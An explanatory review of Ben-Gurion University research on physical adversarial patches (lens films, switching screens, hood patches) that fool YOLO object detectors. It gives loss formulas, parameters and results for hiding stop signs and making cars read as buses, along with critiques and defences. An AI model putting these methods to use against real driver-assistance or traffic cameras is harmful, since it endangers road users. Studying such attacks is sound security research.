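# Yuval Elovici's group on physical adversarial patches against object detectors

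## Object detectors, adversarial patches and the research group

Yuval Elovici, Asaf Shabtai and their students at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, have built physical patterns that make object detectors miss or mislabel objects. Patterns on screens hid a parked car from a detector in up to 90% of video frames, a printed sheet on the hood made a detector label toy cars as buses about 96% of the time, and a translucent film on a camera lens hid about 42% of stop signs. But the screens failed in sunlight, and the patches were often much less effective against detectors other than the one used to make them.

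An object detector is a model that finds the objects in an image and gives each one a box, a class and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, traffic cameras and security cameras use object detectors. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to part of the scene or image, optimized to make such a model err.

Elovici heads Cyber@BGU and is a professor of software and information systems engineering, according to Americans for Ben-Gurion University's *Yuval Elovici bio* (2024). Ben-Gurion University's staff page, *Prof. Asaf Shabtai*, lists Shabtai as a full professor and laboratory head. Elovici is an author of all five papers below, and Shabtai is an author of four of them.

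- Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, fixed flat screens to a car and switched the patches on them as the camera moved.
- Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put a printed film on the camera's lens. The paper appeared at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2021.
- Mathov, Rokach and Elovici (2021), in *Enhancing Real-World Adversarial Patches through 3D Modeling of Complex Target Scenes*, optimized patches inside a 3D digital copy of a real scene. The journal *Neurocomputing* published the work in August 2022.
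- Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, made a patch that changes a car's label to "bus".
- Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used a projector to optimize patches on the object itself.

Tzvika Shapira co-wrote the screen paper, and Avishag Shapira is first author of the label-switch paper. Alon Zolfi, first author of the lens paper, also worked on the label-switch paper. Ben Nassi, last author of the projector paper, is on the faculty of Tel Aviv University, according to Lawfare's *Ben Nassi* profile.

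### From image to detections

The group's usual target is YOLO ("you only look once"), a family of detectors that process the whole image in a single pass. A YOLO model produces a fixed number of candidate boxes, far more than there are objects in the picture. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the output of YOLOv2 as a grid 32 times coarser than the image, with five candidates in every cell. A 416 × 416 pixel image therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates.

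Each candidate box has a position, a size, one objectness score, and a class score for every kind of object the model is trained to detect. The objectness score is the detector's estimate of the probability that the box contains any object, Pr(object). The class score is its estimate of the probability that an object in the box is of a given kind, Pr(class | object). The detector multiplies the two to get the confidence and drops every candidate whose confidence is below a preset threshold.

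If a box around a stop sign has an objectness score of 0.9 and a stop-sign score of 0.8, its confidence is their product, 0.72. At a threshold of 0.4, which Zolfi and colleagues used, the detector reports the sign. A patch that halves both scores lowers the confidence to 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, and the detector no longer reports the sign. Halving only one score gives 0.36, so the detector misses the sign at 0.4 but still reports it at 0.25, the threshold in Shapira and colleagues' experiments. An attack's measured success therefore depends partly on the threshold, which whoever runs the detector can change.

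(Descriptions of this step vary. Hoory and colleagues describe YOLOv2 as filtering on objectness alone. Under that rule a patch that lowers only the class score leaves the box in place, and the box can come out with another label.)

Several candidates usually surround the same object, so a last step called non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It compares boxes of the same class by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted 30 pixels sideways from the other, share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.54. Shapira and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.45, so only the box with the higher confidence would survive. With a shift of 50 pixels, the IoU is 0.33 and the detector would report two objects.

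Hiding an object from a detector is harder than changing the single label an image classifier gives to a whole picture, because the patch must push every candidate box that covers the object below the threshold. If it removes only the best box, the next-best one takes its place, because the box that would have suppressed it is gone. Changing an object's label is hard for a similar reason. Non-maximum suppression works within a class, so if a patch turns only some of a car's boxes into bus boxes, the detector reports both a car and a bus in the same spot. Shapira and colleagues call this "double detection" and count it separately.

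### Optimizing a patch

The Ben-Gurion researchers took much of their method from three earlier papers. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues printed a pattern that made image classifiers ignore the rest of a scene and report a class of the attacker's choosing. Their patch was universal, meaning that one pattern worked on many images. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues attacked a detector with stickers on stop signs. In 2019, Thys and colleagues hid people from a detector by having them hold a patterned cardboard square in front of their bodies.

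Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, while a patch attack freezes the weights and adjusts the patch's pixels. The researchers start from a random pattern, paste it into a batch of images and run the detector on them. Here the loss measures how strongly the detector still responds to the target class, the kind of object the attacker wants missed or mislabelled. The researchers then work backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each pixel. They change all the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. This requires a model whose gradients they can compute, and every operation between the patch and the output, including the pasting, must be differentiable.

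Three losses recur in this literature. The objectness loss is the highest objectness score among all the candidates, the class loss is the highest score for the target class, and the product loss multiplies objectness by class score. Minimizing the maximum eventually lowers all the scores, because the optimizer moves on to the next candidate once the highest score has dropped below it. To make the detector assign a different label, the loss needs an extra term that raises the score of the wanted class.

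Researchers have not settled which loss works best. Thys and colleagues compared all three by pasting patches digitally onto photographs of pedestrians. The detector still found 87% of the people with a control patch of random noise, 78% with the class loss, 39% with the product and 26% with objectness alone. Zolfi and colleagues got adequate results only from the product. In Hoory and colleagues' screen experiments, the product also worked best in most arrangements.

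Hoory and colleagues also mapped the detector's scores cell by cell to see what each loss does. Patches made with the objectness loss lowered objectness across the whole grid, and the detector reported nothing. Patches made with the class loss left objectness alone; in one example the detector outlined the car correctly but labelled it a person. To the researchers' surprise, the product loss did not lower objectness critically either. They concluded that the class score is easier to lower than objectness, and that a low class score is enough to make the product small. This does not explain why different losses worked best for pedestrians and cars. Both teams attacked YOLOv2, so the detector version is not the reason. But one team pasted patches onto photographs of many different people, and the other filmed screens on a car, and either difference could matter.

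### From pixels to a physical pattern

A patch that works in a digital image can fail once it is printed and filmed. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to two steps that digital attacks skip: manufacturing the pattern, which distorts its colours and detail, and filming it, which adds the effects of light, distance, angle, blur and the camera itself. Biton and colleagues measured the gap on five objects and two detectors. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a patch pasted in digitally, and 0.90 with the same patches printed and filmed, so the physical patches lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital ones.

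The standard remedy is to optimize over many random transformations, a method known as expectation over transformation. Instead of lowering the loss for one exact rendering of the patch, the optimizer lowers its average:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(f(x \oplus t(p)))\big]$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a training image, $t$ a randomly drawn transformation, $\oplus$ the pasting step, $f$ the detector and $L$ the loss. Thys and colleagues rotated and rescaled the patch, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise. A pattern that relies on one precise arrangement of pixels does badly on average, so the optimizer moves away from it. The method prepares a patch only for the kinds of variation that are simulated, and it is often unclear how much each transformation contributes, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical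 World*.

Two further terms in the loss deal with the camera and the printer. The smoothness term, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. If the pixel $p_{i,j}$, in row $i$ and column $j$, differs by $v_{i,j}$ from the pixel below it and by $h_{i,j}$ from the pixel to its right, then

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{v_{i,j}^2 + h_{i,j}^2}$$

A low value means broad areas of similar colour, which a camera captures better than fine speckle. The non-printability score takes each pixel of the patch, finds the nearest colour in a set $C$ that a printer can produce, and sums the distances:

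$$NPS(p) = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} |p_{i,j} - c|$$

The non-printability score is zero when every colour is printable. This score and the smoothness term can weaken the attack, since they rule out patterns that might fool the detector better, and researchers set their weights by trial. Not every attack needs both. Hoory and colleagues dropped the non-printability score because they showed their patches on screens, and Zolfi and colleagues used no separate smoothness term because they built their patch from a few blurred ovals.

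### Measuring success

Average precision (AP) is a standard measure of detector performance. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. For a given class, AP is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall over all thresholds. A good detector has a high AP, and a successful attack reduces it.

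In the lens experiments, the fooling rate is the share of objects of a class that the detector fails to report at one fixed threshold. In the screen experiments, the attack success rate is the share of video frames in which the detector does not report the car as a car. A frame in which the detector labels the car a truck therefore counts as a success, although the difference hardly matters for avoiding a collision. For the label switch, Shapira and colleagues count the share of patched cars that the detector labels as the chosen class.

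These numbers can't be converted into one another, but the lens paper's introduction gives two different measures as decreases in average precision (AP). On digital images, Zolfi and colleagues lowered the AP for stop signs from 95.17% to 52.7%, a loss of 42.47 points. With a real film on a real lens, they measured a fooling rate of 42.27%, which is the share of signs missed at a threshold of 0.4. The similarity of the two figures is not evidence that the patch lost none of its effect when printed.

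Each of these figures also has to be compared with the result for a meaningless pattern of the same size, because random noise alone hid 13% of the people in the pedestrian test.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model sets out what the attacker can reach, what they know and what they are trying to achieve. The five papers differ on all three, and these differences matter as much as the choice of metric when interpreting the results.

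Most patch attacks require access to the object. The screens and the hood patch require access to the car, which a car's owner already has. The lens film requires access to the camera instead, for instance through its supply chain, and then affects every stop sign the camera records. An attacker with a projector changes only the light falling on the object. Biton and colleagues assume a clear line of sight, a place to set up a projector and a camera, and a stationary object with a suitable surface.

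Hoory and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's internals and can compute gradients on it directly. A black-box attacker doesn't have the internals, but can optimize a patch on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the target, a property called transferability. Shapira and colleagues assume an attacker between these two, who knows that the system runs one of several common detectors but not which one.

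A single paper can contain more than one threat model. Wei and colleagues list the lens attack as a black-box attack on traffic light recognition. That describes a demonstration in which Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured film on a Tesla's camera, but not their main experiment, for which they computed the pattern with full access to YOLOv5.

The goals also differ in difficulty. The screens succeed if the detector doesn't output "car". The hood patch has to make the detector output one particular wrong label. The lens film has to hide stop signs while the detector still finds all other kinds of object (the untargeted classes). Without that condition the problem would be trivial, because an opaque sticker over the lens would hide everything.

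*AdvScene* (2026), a proposal for testing whether patches remain effective across a real scene, covers only fixed, printable patches on an object's surface and excludes displays that change over time. Of the group's attacks on detectors, only the hood patch falls within that scope.

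## The Translucent Patch on a camera lens

Zolfi and colleagues assume that the attacker can attach a small printed film to the camera's lens but never touches a stop sign. The attacker doesn't have to patch signs one by one, but a single pattern has to hide every stop sign the car approaches, at any size and anywhere in the picture.

Other researchers have doubts about this threat model. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), a paper on attacking the signs themselves, calls direct access to the camera unrealistic. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), He, Zhuang and colleagues consider access plausible because cars are often unattended when parked or being serviced. But they expect a routine inspection to expose a sticker, since there is no innocent reason for one to be on a lens. If the camera arrived with the film already on it, the attacker would not need access to the car, but whoever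 installs or services the camera could still notice the film.

### An earlier sticker against classifiers

The idea of attacking the lens goes back to Li, Schmidt and Kolter's *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). They put six small dots on a camera lens and ran an image classifier, ResNet-50, on what the camera filmed. A dot on the lens is far out of focus, so it appears in the image as a blurred, see-through spot. Below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot makes the spot fainter but no smaller, so stickers on a lens can't produce the fine speckle of most adversarial patterns.

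Li and colleagues designed each sticker to produce one particular wrong label. In 1,000 frames of a street sign, the classifier output "guitar pick" 605 times and the correct label 194 times. Across five such tests, it output the chosen wrong label in 53% of frames and the correct one in 27%. A random smudge would hardly ever produce "guitar pick", so these results are good evidence that the pattern itself matters. A comparison with a random pattern matters more for an attack that hides objects, because any dirt on a lens can make a detector miss an object.

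### How the pattern works

Zolfi and colleagues built their patch from eight blurred ovals. The optimizer can change each oval's position (two numbers), size (one), shear (two, which set its slant) and colour (three). That makes 64 numbers, far fewer than in a patch with freely chosen pixels. Li and colleagues had tried dot positions on a grid and picked from ten colours. Zolfi and colleagues made all these properties continuous, so they could optimize the whole pattern with gradients.

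To simulate the film, they used alpha blending, which Li and colleagues had also used. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of the scene and the patch:

$$\text{new pixel} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{patch colour}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). If the original pixel has a brightness of 200, the patch colour is 50 and the opacity is 0.4, the new value is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. A neighbouring pixel of 100 becomes 80, so the contrast between the two falls from 100 to 60. The opacity stays near its maximum over the inner half of each oval and falls to a tenth of that at the edge, where the pixel of 200 would drop only to 194.

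The loss has four parts:

$$\ell = 0.74\,\ell_{\text{sign}} + 0.15\,\ell_{\text{box}} + 0.1\,\ell_{\text{others}} + 0.01\,\ell_{\text{print}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{sign}}$ is the detector's confidence in the stop sign (the product loss).
- $\ell_{\text{box}}$ is the IoU between the predicted box and the sign's true box. Lowering it pushes the box off the sign, which does some damage even when the detector still reports one.
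- $\ell_{\text{others}}$ is the average change in confidence for the untargeted classes between the clean and the patched image. If confidence in a car goes from 0.8 to 0.6, the car contributes 0.2.
- $\ell_{\text{print}}$ is the non-printability score.

The researchers found the weights by grid search. The search could set either of the first two weights to zero, but both ended up nonzero. The weights don't rank the four parts by importance, since the parts have different scales. The published tables contain no run without $\ell_{\text{others}}$, so it is hard to tell how much this term protects the other classes.

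### Results on digital images

The researchers collected about 1,750 images with stop signs from three driving datasets. They optimized the patch on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, which consists of video frames of US roads. YOLOv5's AP for stop signs fell from 95.17% to 52.7%. For the other classes (people, bicycles, cars, buses, trucks, traffic lights and fire hydrants), it fell from 100% to 82.69%, which is about 10 points lower than the AP with randomly placed ovals.

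The test dataset has labels only for traffic signs, so the researchers used YOLOv5 to label everything else in the clean images. The 82.69% therefore measures how closely YOLOv5's output with the patch matches its output without it. This is why the score without the patch is 100%, which no real detector achieves. A pedestrian that YOLOv5 missed in the clean image doesn't count.

More ovals or a higher opacity hide more stop signs, but they also do more damage to the other classes:

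| Ovals | Maximum opacity | AP, stop signs | AP, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.4 | 91.15% | 95.44% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 77.45% | 91.72% |
| 7 | 0.4 | 65.01% | 83.23% |
| 8 (main patch) | 0.4 | 52.7% | 82.69% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 53.11% | 77.65% |
| 15 | 0.4 | 47.9% | 72.49% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 93.85% | 98.26% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 70.13% | 88.25% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 51.75% | 81.93% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 38.61% | 78.76% |
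| 8 | 0.9 | 36.55% | 70.45% |

At the top of the opacity range, going from 0.7 to 0.9 is a poor tradeoff for the attacker because it lowers detection of stop signs by only 2 more points but detection of everything else by 8, and it makes the pattern easier for people to see.

The main patch also does suspiciously well compared with its neighbours in the table. Going from seven ovals to eight lowers the AP for stop signs by 12 points, but using ten lowers it no further. Raising the opacity from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by 17 points, and from 0.4 to 0.5 by only one more. The researchers may have tuned the attack at this setting, or they may have had a lucky run. They give only one result per setting, so we can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

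The patch transferred well to two detectors not used to optimize it. The AP for stop signs fell from 81.54% to 57.36% on YOLOv2, and from 94.31% to 54.53% on Faster R-CNN, which, unlike YOLO, first proposes regions and then classifies them. The drop of almost 40 points on Faster R-CNN is close to the 42 points on YOLOv5. The other classes lost 4 points on YOLOv2 and 8 on Faster R-CNN. The patch may transfer well because its large, soft spots have little fine detail that could be specific to one network. But Zolfi and colleagues give no random-patch result for these two detectors, so any eight ovals might cause some of the drop.

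### Results with a printed film

For the physical test, the researchers put the film on a webcam, pointed the webcam at a 21-inch monitor that played the test videos, and ran YOLOv5 on the recording. They used the detector's output without a film as the reference. These are the fooling rates:

| Film on the lens | Stop signs | Other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimized ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
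| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Optimization added 21.7 points for stop signs and 2.27 points for the other classes. Randomly placed ovals achieved about half of the effect on stop signs, and optimization accounts for the rest. The optimized film was selective, hiding signs about twice as often as other objects, while the random film hid both at nearly the same rate. Zolfi and colleagues emphasize that the detector still found nearly 80% of the other objects, but it also found about 81% of them behind the random film. The detector probably still finds most of those objects because the film is faint. The comparison also seems to rest on a single random patch, and other random colours and positions might have hidden more signs or fewer.

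Filming a monitor is a much easier test than filming a road because a monitor is flat and evenly lit, everything on it is at the same distance from the lens, and no sunlight falls on the film. The test shows that the printed ovals look enough like the simulated ones to work, but not how they perform behind a windscreen or in glare.

The researchers also noticed that in most scenes the detector did find the stop sign, but very late. The 42.27% seems to be based on every appearance of a sign in every frame. If so, a detector could miss 42% of the appearances and still find every sign before the car reaches it. Whether that matters depends on what the car does with a detection. At 30 miles an hour a car covers about 13 metres each second, so a sign detected in the last second is of little use for braking. For a system that only has to show the driver a stop sign on the dashboard, one late detection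 may be enough.

### Commercial cars

In their Tesla demonstration, Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured film, not the optimized patch, over the front camera of a Model X. With cyan film, the car's display showed a red traffic light as green, and with red film the car failed to detect a stop sign. They present this as a motivating example and don't say how often they tried it. In the webcam test, plain red and cyan films made YOLOv5 miss more than 80% of other objects, so the Tesla result is not evidence that a film can selectively hide stop signs from a commercial car. A later survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), blurs the distinction between the plain film and the optimized patch by crediting the Translucent Patch with deceiving the car's driver-assistance system.

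Researchers have tested commercial cars more thoroughly with patterns on the signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes attacks that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published hiding attacks on four recent car models. They optimized the patterns on two public detectors and tested them on stop signs and speed limit signs, running each of 30 combinations three times. Two combinations worked every time, both on the stop sign function of the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

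Wang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to memory. They showed a sign to each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. A hiding attack on such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, because a lapse of a second or less can be enough for the car to store the sign. If the approach contains $m$ moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, the sign stays hidden with probability $x^m$. With $x$ at 42%, roughly the lens film's fooling rate, this probability is 18% for two moments and just over 1% for five. Late detection lowers the attacker's odds further, since the probability of hiding the sign is then close to zero in the last stretch.

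Wang and colleagues, with full access to the detector, reproduced the stop sign stickers that Eykholt and colleagues introduced in 2018. The stickers hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but their estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%.

But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign function, and the car fooled by two of them had it. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the public ones. The formula also counts any detection before the car passes the sign as a failure for the attacker, which is reasonable for a dashboard display but less so for automatic braking. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles an hour and put nothing on the lenses, so how well an optimized film would work on these cars is unknown.

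### Later attacks on the lens

Later researchers have mostly looked for simpler or less conspicuous ways to tamper with the optics. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes Adversarial Color Film, which places a single coloured film between the lens and the object. In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Tian and colleagues (2023) replaced the eight ovals with one translucent strip and used a black-box search to choose its position, width, colour and transparency. The attack succeeded 96.31% and 78.16% of the time in two indoor tests and 88.31% of the time outdoors. They contrast these rates with the Translucent Patch's 42.27% and argue that the earlier patch sacrificed robustness for subtlety. But the percentages aren't comparable, because they used different signs and a different set-up.

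Other attacks target distance estimation instead of object detection. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes placing a small extra lens in front of the camera, which changes the apparent size of objects and therefore a model's estimate of their distance. The average error was 11.48% with a concave lens and 29.84% with a convex one.

He and colleagues used scratches on a transparent cover in front of the lens. When a bright light such as a headlight hits a scratch, a streak appears in the image. On a driving dataset, simulated streaks caused models that estimate depth from one image to place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. Their control was more careful than the Translucent Patch's because they averaged over many random scratches. For the model with the 32% shift, random scratches moved the estimate by about 3%.

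Unlike a film, a scratch has almost no effect without the right light. With the target car's lights off, real scratched covers changed the estimated distance by less than 2% on average. In simulated tests, the attack was weaker on models that detect objects in 3D, shifting estimated distances by at most 8.5% on average. With a real scratched cover, however, the shift on one of these models reached 16.9% at night. The group has not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have them.

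### Detecting a tampered lens

Zolfi and colleagues propose anomaly detection and active sensor checks as countermeasures, but they don't develop or test either. In principle a film should be easy to detect because it stays in the same place in the image while the scenery moves, but existing monitors check for cruder damage.

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, built a tamper alarm for surveillance cameras that compares each frame's brightness and texture with a reference from earlier, clean frames. It raised no false alarms in about nine hours of ordinary footage, but they explicitly exclude subtle partial covers from what it can catch. In their main test, the alarm for a covered lens requires texture to fall below 45% of the reference. But under alpha blending, a uniform film with an opacity of 0.4 leaves 60% of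 the contrast even if it covers the whole view, and the ovals cover only part of it. If the film is on the lens from the start, the reference is also recorded through it, and the start-up check catches only images that are almost black or almost featureless.

Car makers' suppliers have a related problem with dirt on the lens. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes work on removing traces of dirt or water from the image, training networks to cope with bad conditions, and detecting that something is blocking the lens. All three are short of data. A soiling detector might well notice a coloured film, but one trained on mud and raindrops could also miss a few faint ovals.

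Cleaning up the image or retraining the model did not stop the scratch attack. Elovici and colleagues tried two programs that remove lens flare. By day, these removed more than half of the shift in estimated distance, but at night they reduced a 23% shift only to 21.5% and 19.6%. They also retrained the model on scratched images, but new scratches optimized against the retrained model caused shifts about as large as before. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path.

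A second sensor would help only if the system can tell which of the two is correct. When He and colleagues scratched the cover of only one camera in a stereo pair, the pair measured a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. For stop signs, a map could provide an independent check. Wang and colleagues looked through the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the system uses anything besides the camera.

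## Patches on cars: switching screens and false labels

Unlike a film on the lens, a patch on an object looks different as the camera moves. The apparent width of a flat patch shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, so a patch 20 cm wide looks 10 cm wide from 60 degrees off its axis and 3.5 cm wide from 80 degrees. A camera at the side of a car can't see a patch on the back.

Researchers often test a patch by pasting it into flat images and warping it, which can hide this problem. When *AdvScene* compared that method with real photographs, the two agreed 93.54% of the time overall, but from close, oblique angles the pasted patches often seemed to work where the physical ones almost never did. However, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes patches on cut-outs of people that kept some of their effect even at extreme angles.

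One response is to cover the whole vehicle with a pattern, but according to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), the optimizer tends to concentrate the effect at the front and rear rather than the sides. Mathov and colleagues instead optimized the patch in a 3D model of the scene, and Hoory and colleagues changed the pattern as the camera moved.

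### Screens that switch patterns

Hoory and colleagues considered two situations, a drone tracking a parked car and a truck driving past a speed camera. They tested the first, using a phone camera in place of the drone. They fixed screens to the back and left side of a car, filmed it from many angles and marked the corners of the screens in each of 471 training frames. This let them paste a pattern onto each screen in the right perspective and optimize it against YOLOv2.

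To decide how many patterns to use, they split the training images by camera angle:

1. Optimize one pattern per screen for the whole range of angles, and measure the success rate on test images.
2. Split the range in two, optimize separate patterns for each part, and test them on images from that part.
3. If the success rate rises, split the range into three parts, and so on. When a split brings no improvement, stop and keep the previous patterns.

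A narrower range makes the optimizer's problem easier but leaves fewer training images for each pattern. On digital images, switching usually raised the success rate up to three parts, after which the rate fell. The rule can stop too early, since it never tries four parts if three do no better than two. It also uses the test images to choose the number of patterns, which makes the best score somewhat optimistic.

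For the physical tests, the researchers moved the camera around the car in an underground car park, keeping it four metres away, and set YOLOv2's threshold at 0.5. These are the attack success rates for patterns made with each of the three losses:

| View and patterns | Objectness loss | Class loss | Product loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back, one screen, one pattern | 24.8% | 37% | 43.42% |
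| Two screens, one pattern each | 28.45% | 62.39% | 74% |
| Two screens, two patterns each | 40% | 81% | 67.61% |
| Two screens, three patterns each | 29.4% | 35.35% | 63.74% |
| Two screens, four patterns each | 25.13% | 17.4% | 51.89% |
| Left side, one pattern | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
| Left side, two patterns | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Full 90 degrees | 40% | 41.3% | 80% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 90%" comes from the left side, where the screen showed a single fixed pattern. The best result over the full quarter circle was 80%. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) repeats the 90% in its description of the switching attack without mentioning that the pattern was fixed.

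The results support adding a second screen much more strongly than switching between patterns. With the product loss, the second screen added 31 points. Switching between two patterns raised the best result from the back by only 7 points, from 74% to 81%, and it made the product-loss patterns worse. From the side, switching between two patterns instead of using one cut the success rate from 90% to 12%. A pattern optimized for half the angles should do at least as well on that half as a pattern optimized for all of them. So either half the images were too few to optimize a pattern well, or the results vary a lot from one optimization to the next. Hoory and colleagues report one result per setting, so we can't tell which.

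They also give no success rate for blank screens, although a screen covers part of the car and could by itself make the car harder to recognize. The objectness-loss patterns are a rough control for the side view. Those patterns never hid the car there, so a lit screen with a colourful pattern is not enough, and the 90% must come from the particular pattern. The back view has no such control, and even the weakest patterns worked there in 17.4% of frames.

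The attack was much less successful in physical tests than in digital ones. In a digital test with one pattern on a 28-inch screen, which covers 15% of the car's back, it succeeded in over 90% of frames across a range of 120 degrees. In the physical test with one screen, the success rate was 43.42%.

### Labels, other cars and sunlight

In some of the successful frames, YOLOv2 had labelled the car a bus or a truck, which makes little difference to a driving system. The researchers therefore made a variant whose loss adds up the scores for "car", "bus" and "truck", and counted a frame as a success only if the detector reported none of the three. This variant had a success rate of 72% over the full 90 degrees, and most of the resulting labels were "cake", "boat", "person" and "traffic light". That figure may overstate the danger on the road, because a driving system should also stop for a person,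 but any of these labels might be enough for a driver trying to avoid a speed camera.

The patterns transferred better to other cars than to other detectors. Hoory and colleagues optimized them on a Hyundai Elantra. The success rate was 71% on a Fiat Tipo of similar shape and colour, and 51% on a Toyota Corolla of a different colour. It was at most 13.8% on YOLOv3, the detector most closely related to the one they attacked, and the attack didn't transfer to Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN. Outdoors at noon on a sunny day, the best patterns succeeded in only 23.2% of frames, because sunlight reflected off the screens and washed out the patterns.

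The researchers switched the patterns by hand. A working version would need a system that locates the camera and estimates its angle, which they did not include. The effect of a wrong estimate on the attack is unknown, though the results with fixed patterns suggest that an attacker might not need to switch very often.

*Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a later attack that used a screen on a moving robot car. The attack targeted a nearby traffic sign instead of the car carrying the screen. The researchers also trained a network to simulate how a screen's colours and contrast change when a camera films it. Hoory and colleagues had approximated this effect with random changes in brightness, contrast and noise.

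### Making a car look like a bus

Shapira and colleagues avoided much of the viewpoint problem by choosing a fixed traffic camera as their target. The camera films approaching cars from above and in front, so a patch on the hood stays visible for most of the approach. Some traffic systems use cameras to control the lights and give priority to buses and emergency vehicles. If the detector labels a car as a bus, the car might get a green light it isn't entitled to.

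The attacker in this threat model needs a few minutes of video from the camera or from one with a similar view. Shapira and colleagues used ordinary traffic footage and pasted the same patch onto every suitable car in each frame. The patch therefore had to work on cars of many colours and models, at many distances, whereas Hoory and colleagues had optimized theirs on a single car.

Earlier attacks on people pasted the patch at the centre of the detector's box. On a car, that point is usually the windscreen, and the hood's position within the box depends on where the car is in the frame. The projection function moves the patch accordingly:

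$$x' = x + \alpha\,\big(y\cdot\max(x,\,1-x)\big)^2\,(x-0.5)$$

$$y' = y + \beta\,y^2\,(y-0.5)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the centre of the car's box, as fractions of the frame's width and height measured from the top left, and $x'$ and $y'$ are the centre of the patch. For a car near the right edge, at $x = 0.9$ and $y = 0.6$, with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the patch moves towards the edge by 2.3% of the frame's width and down by 3.6% of its height. For a distant car in the middle of the road, at $x = 0.5$ and $y = 0.3$, the patch moves up by 1.8% and does not move sideways. The formula is a rule of thumb that uses no 3D geometry, and the researchers used different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for different cameras.

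The loss has to change the label of every box on the car without removing the boxes. For each car in the clean frame, the researchers collect all the candidate boxes in the patched frame that overlap it with an IoU of at least 0.45, whatever their label. The loss, apart from the smoothness term, is then

$$\ell = 0.2\,\ell_{\text{car}} + 0.8\,\ell_{\text{bus}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{car}}$ is the average of $-\ln(1-\text{car score})$ over the boxes still labelled "car", and $\ell_{\text{bus}}$ is the average of $-\ln(\text{bus score})$ over all the collected boxes. A box with a car score of 0.9 and a bus score of 0.05 contributes 0.46 through the first term and 2.40 through the second, so the optimizer mostly works on raising the bus score. If the car score fell first, the box could drop below the confidence threshold and disappear from the training.

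The patch worked better when the researchers collected boxes by overlap. When they used only the boxes that the detector still labelled "car", the patch switched 55.3% of cars instead of 94.6%, and double detections rose from 12.2% to 42.6%.

### Results of the label switch

On digital images from three cameras, the patches changed the labels of 88% to 94.6% of cars to "bus", including when the researchers optimized a patch on one camera's footage and tested it on another's. Patches of random pixels changed the labels of 4.2% to 13.3% of cars.

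The 94.6% must include some of the 12.2% of cars that the detector reported as both a car and a bus, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. The share reported only as a bus must therefore be between 82% and 88%. A traffic system that looks for buses might give priority in either case, but a car and a bus detected in the same spot would be an easy warning sign to check for.

A patch optimized on YOLOv5 switched only 9.7% of cars on YOLOv3 and 10.4% on YOLOv4. Optimizing one patch on all three models raised these figures to 77.8% and 87.6%, but lowered the figure on YOLOv5 from 94.6% to 86.3%. Such a patch suits an attacker who knows only that the system runs one of these three models. On Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimization, the same patch switched 56.9% of cars, with many double detections.

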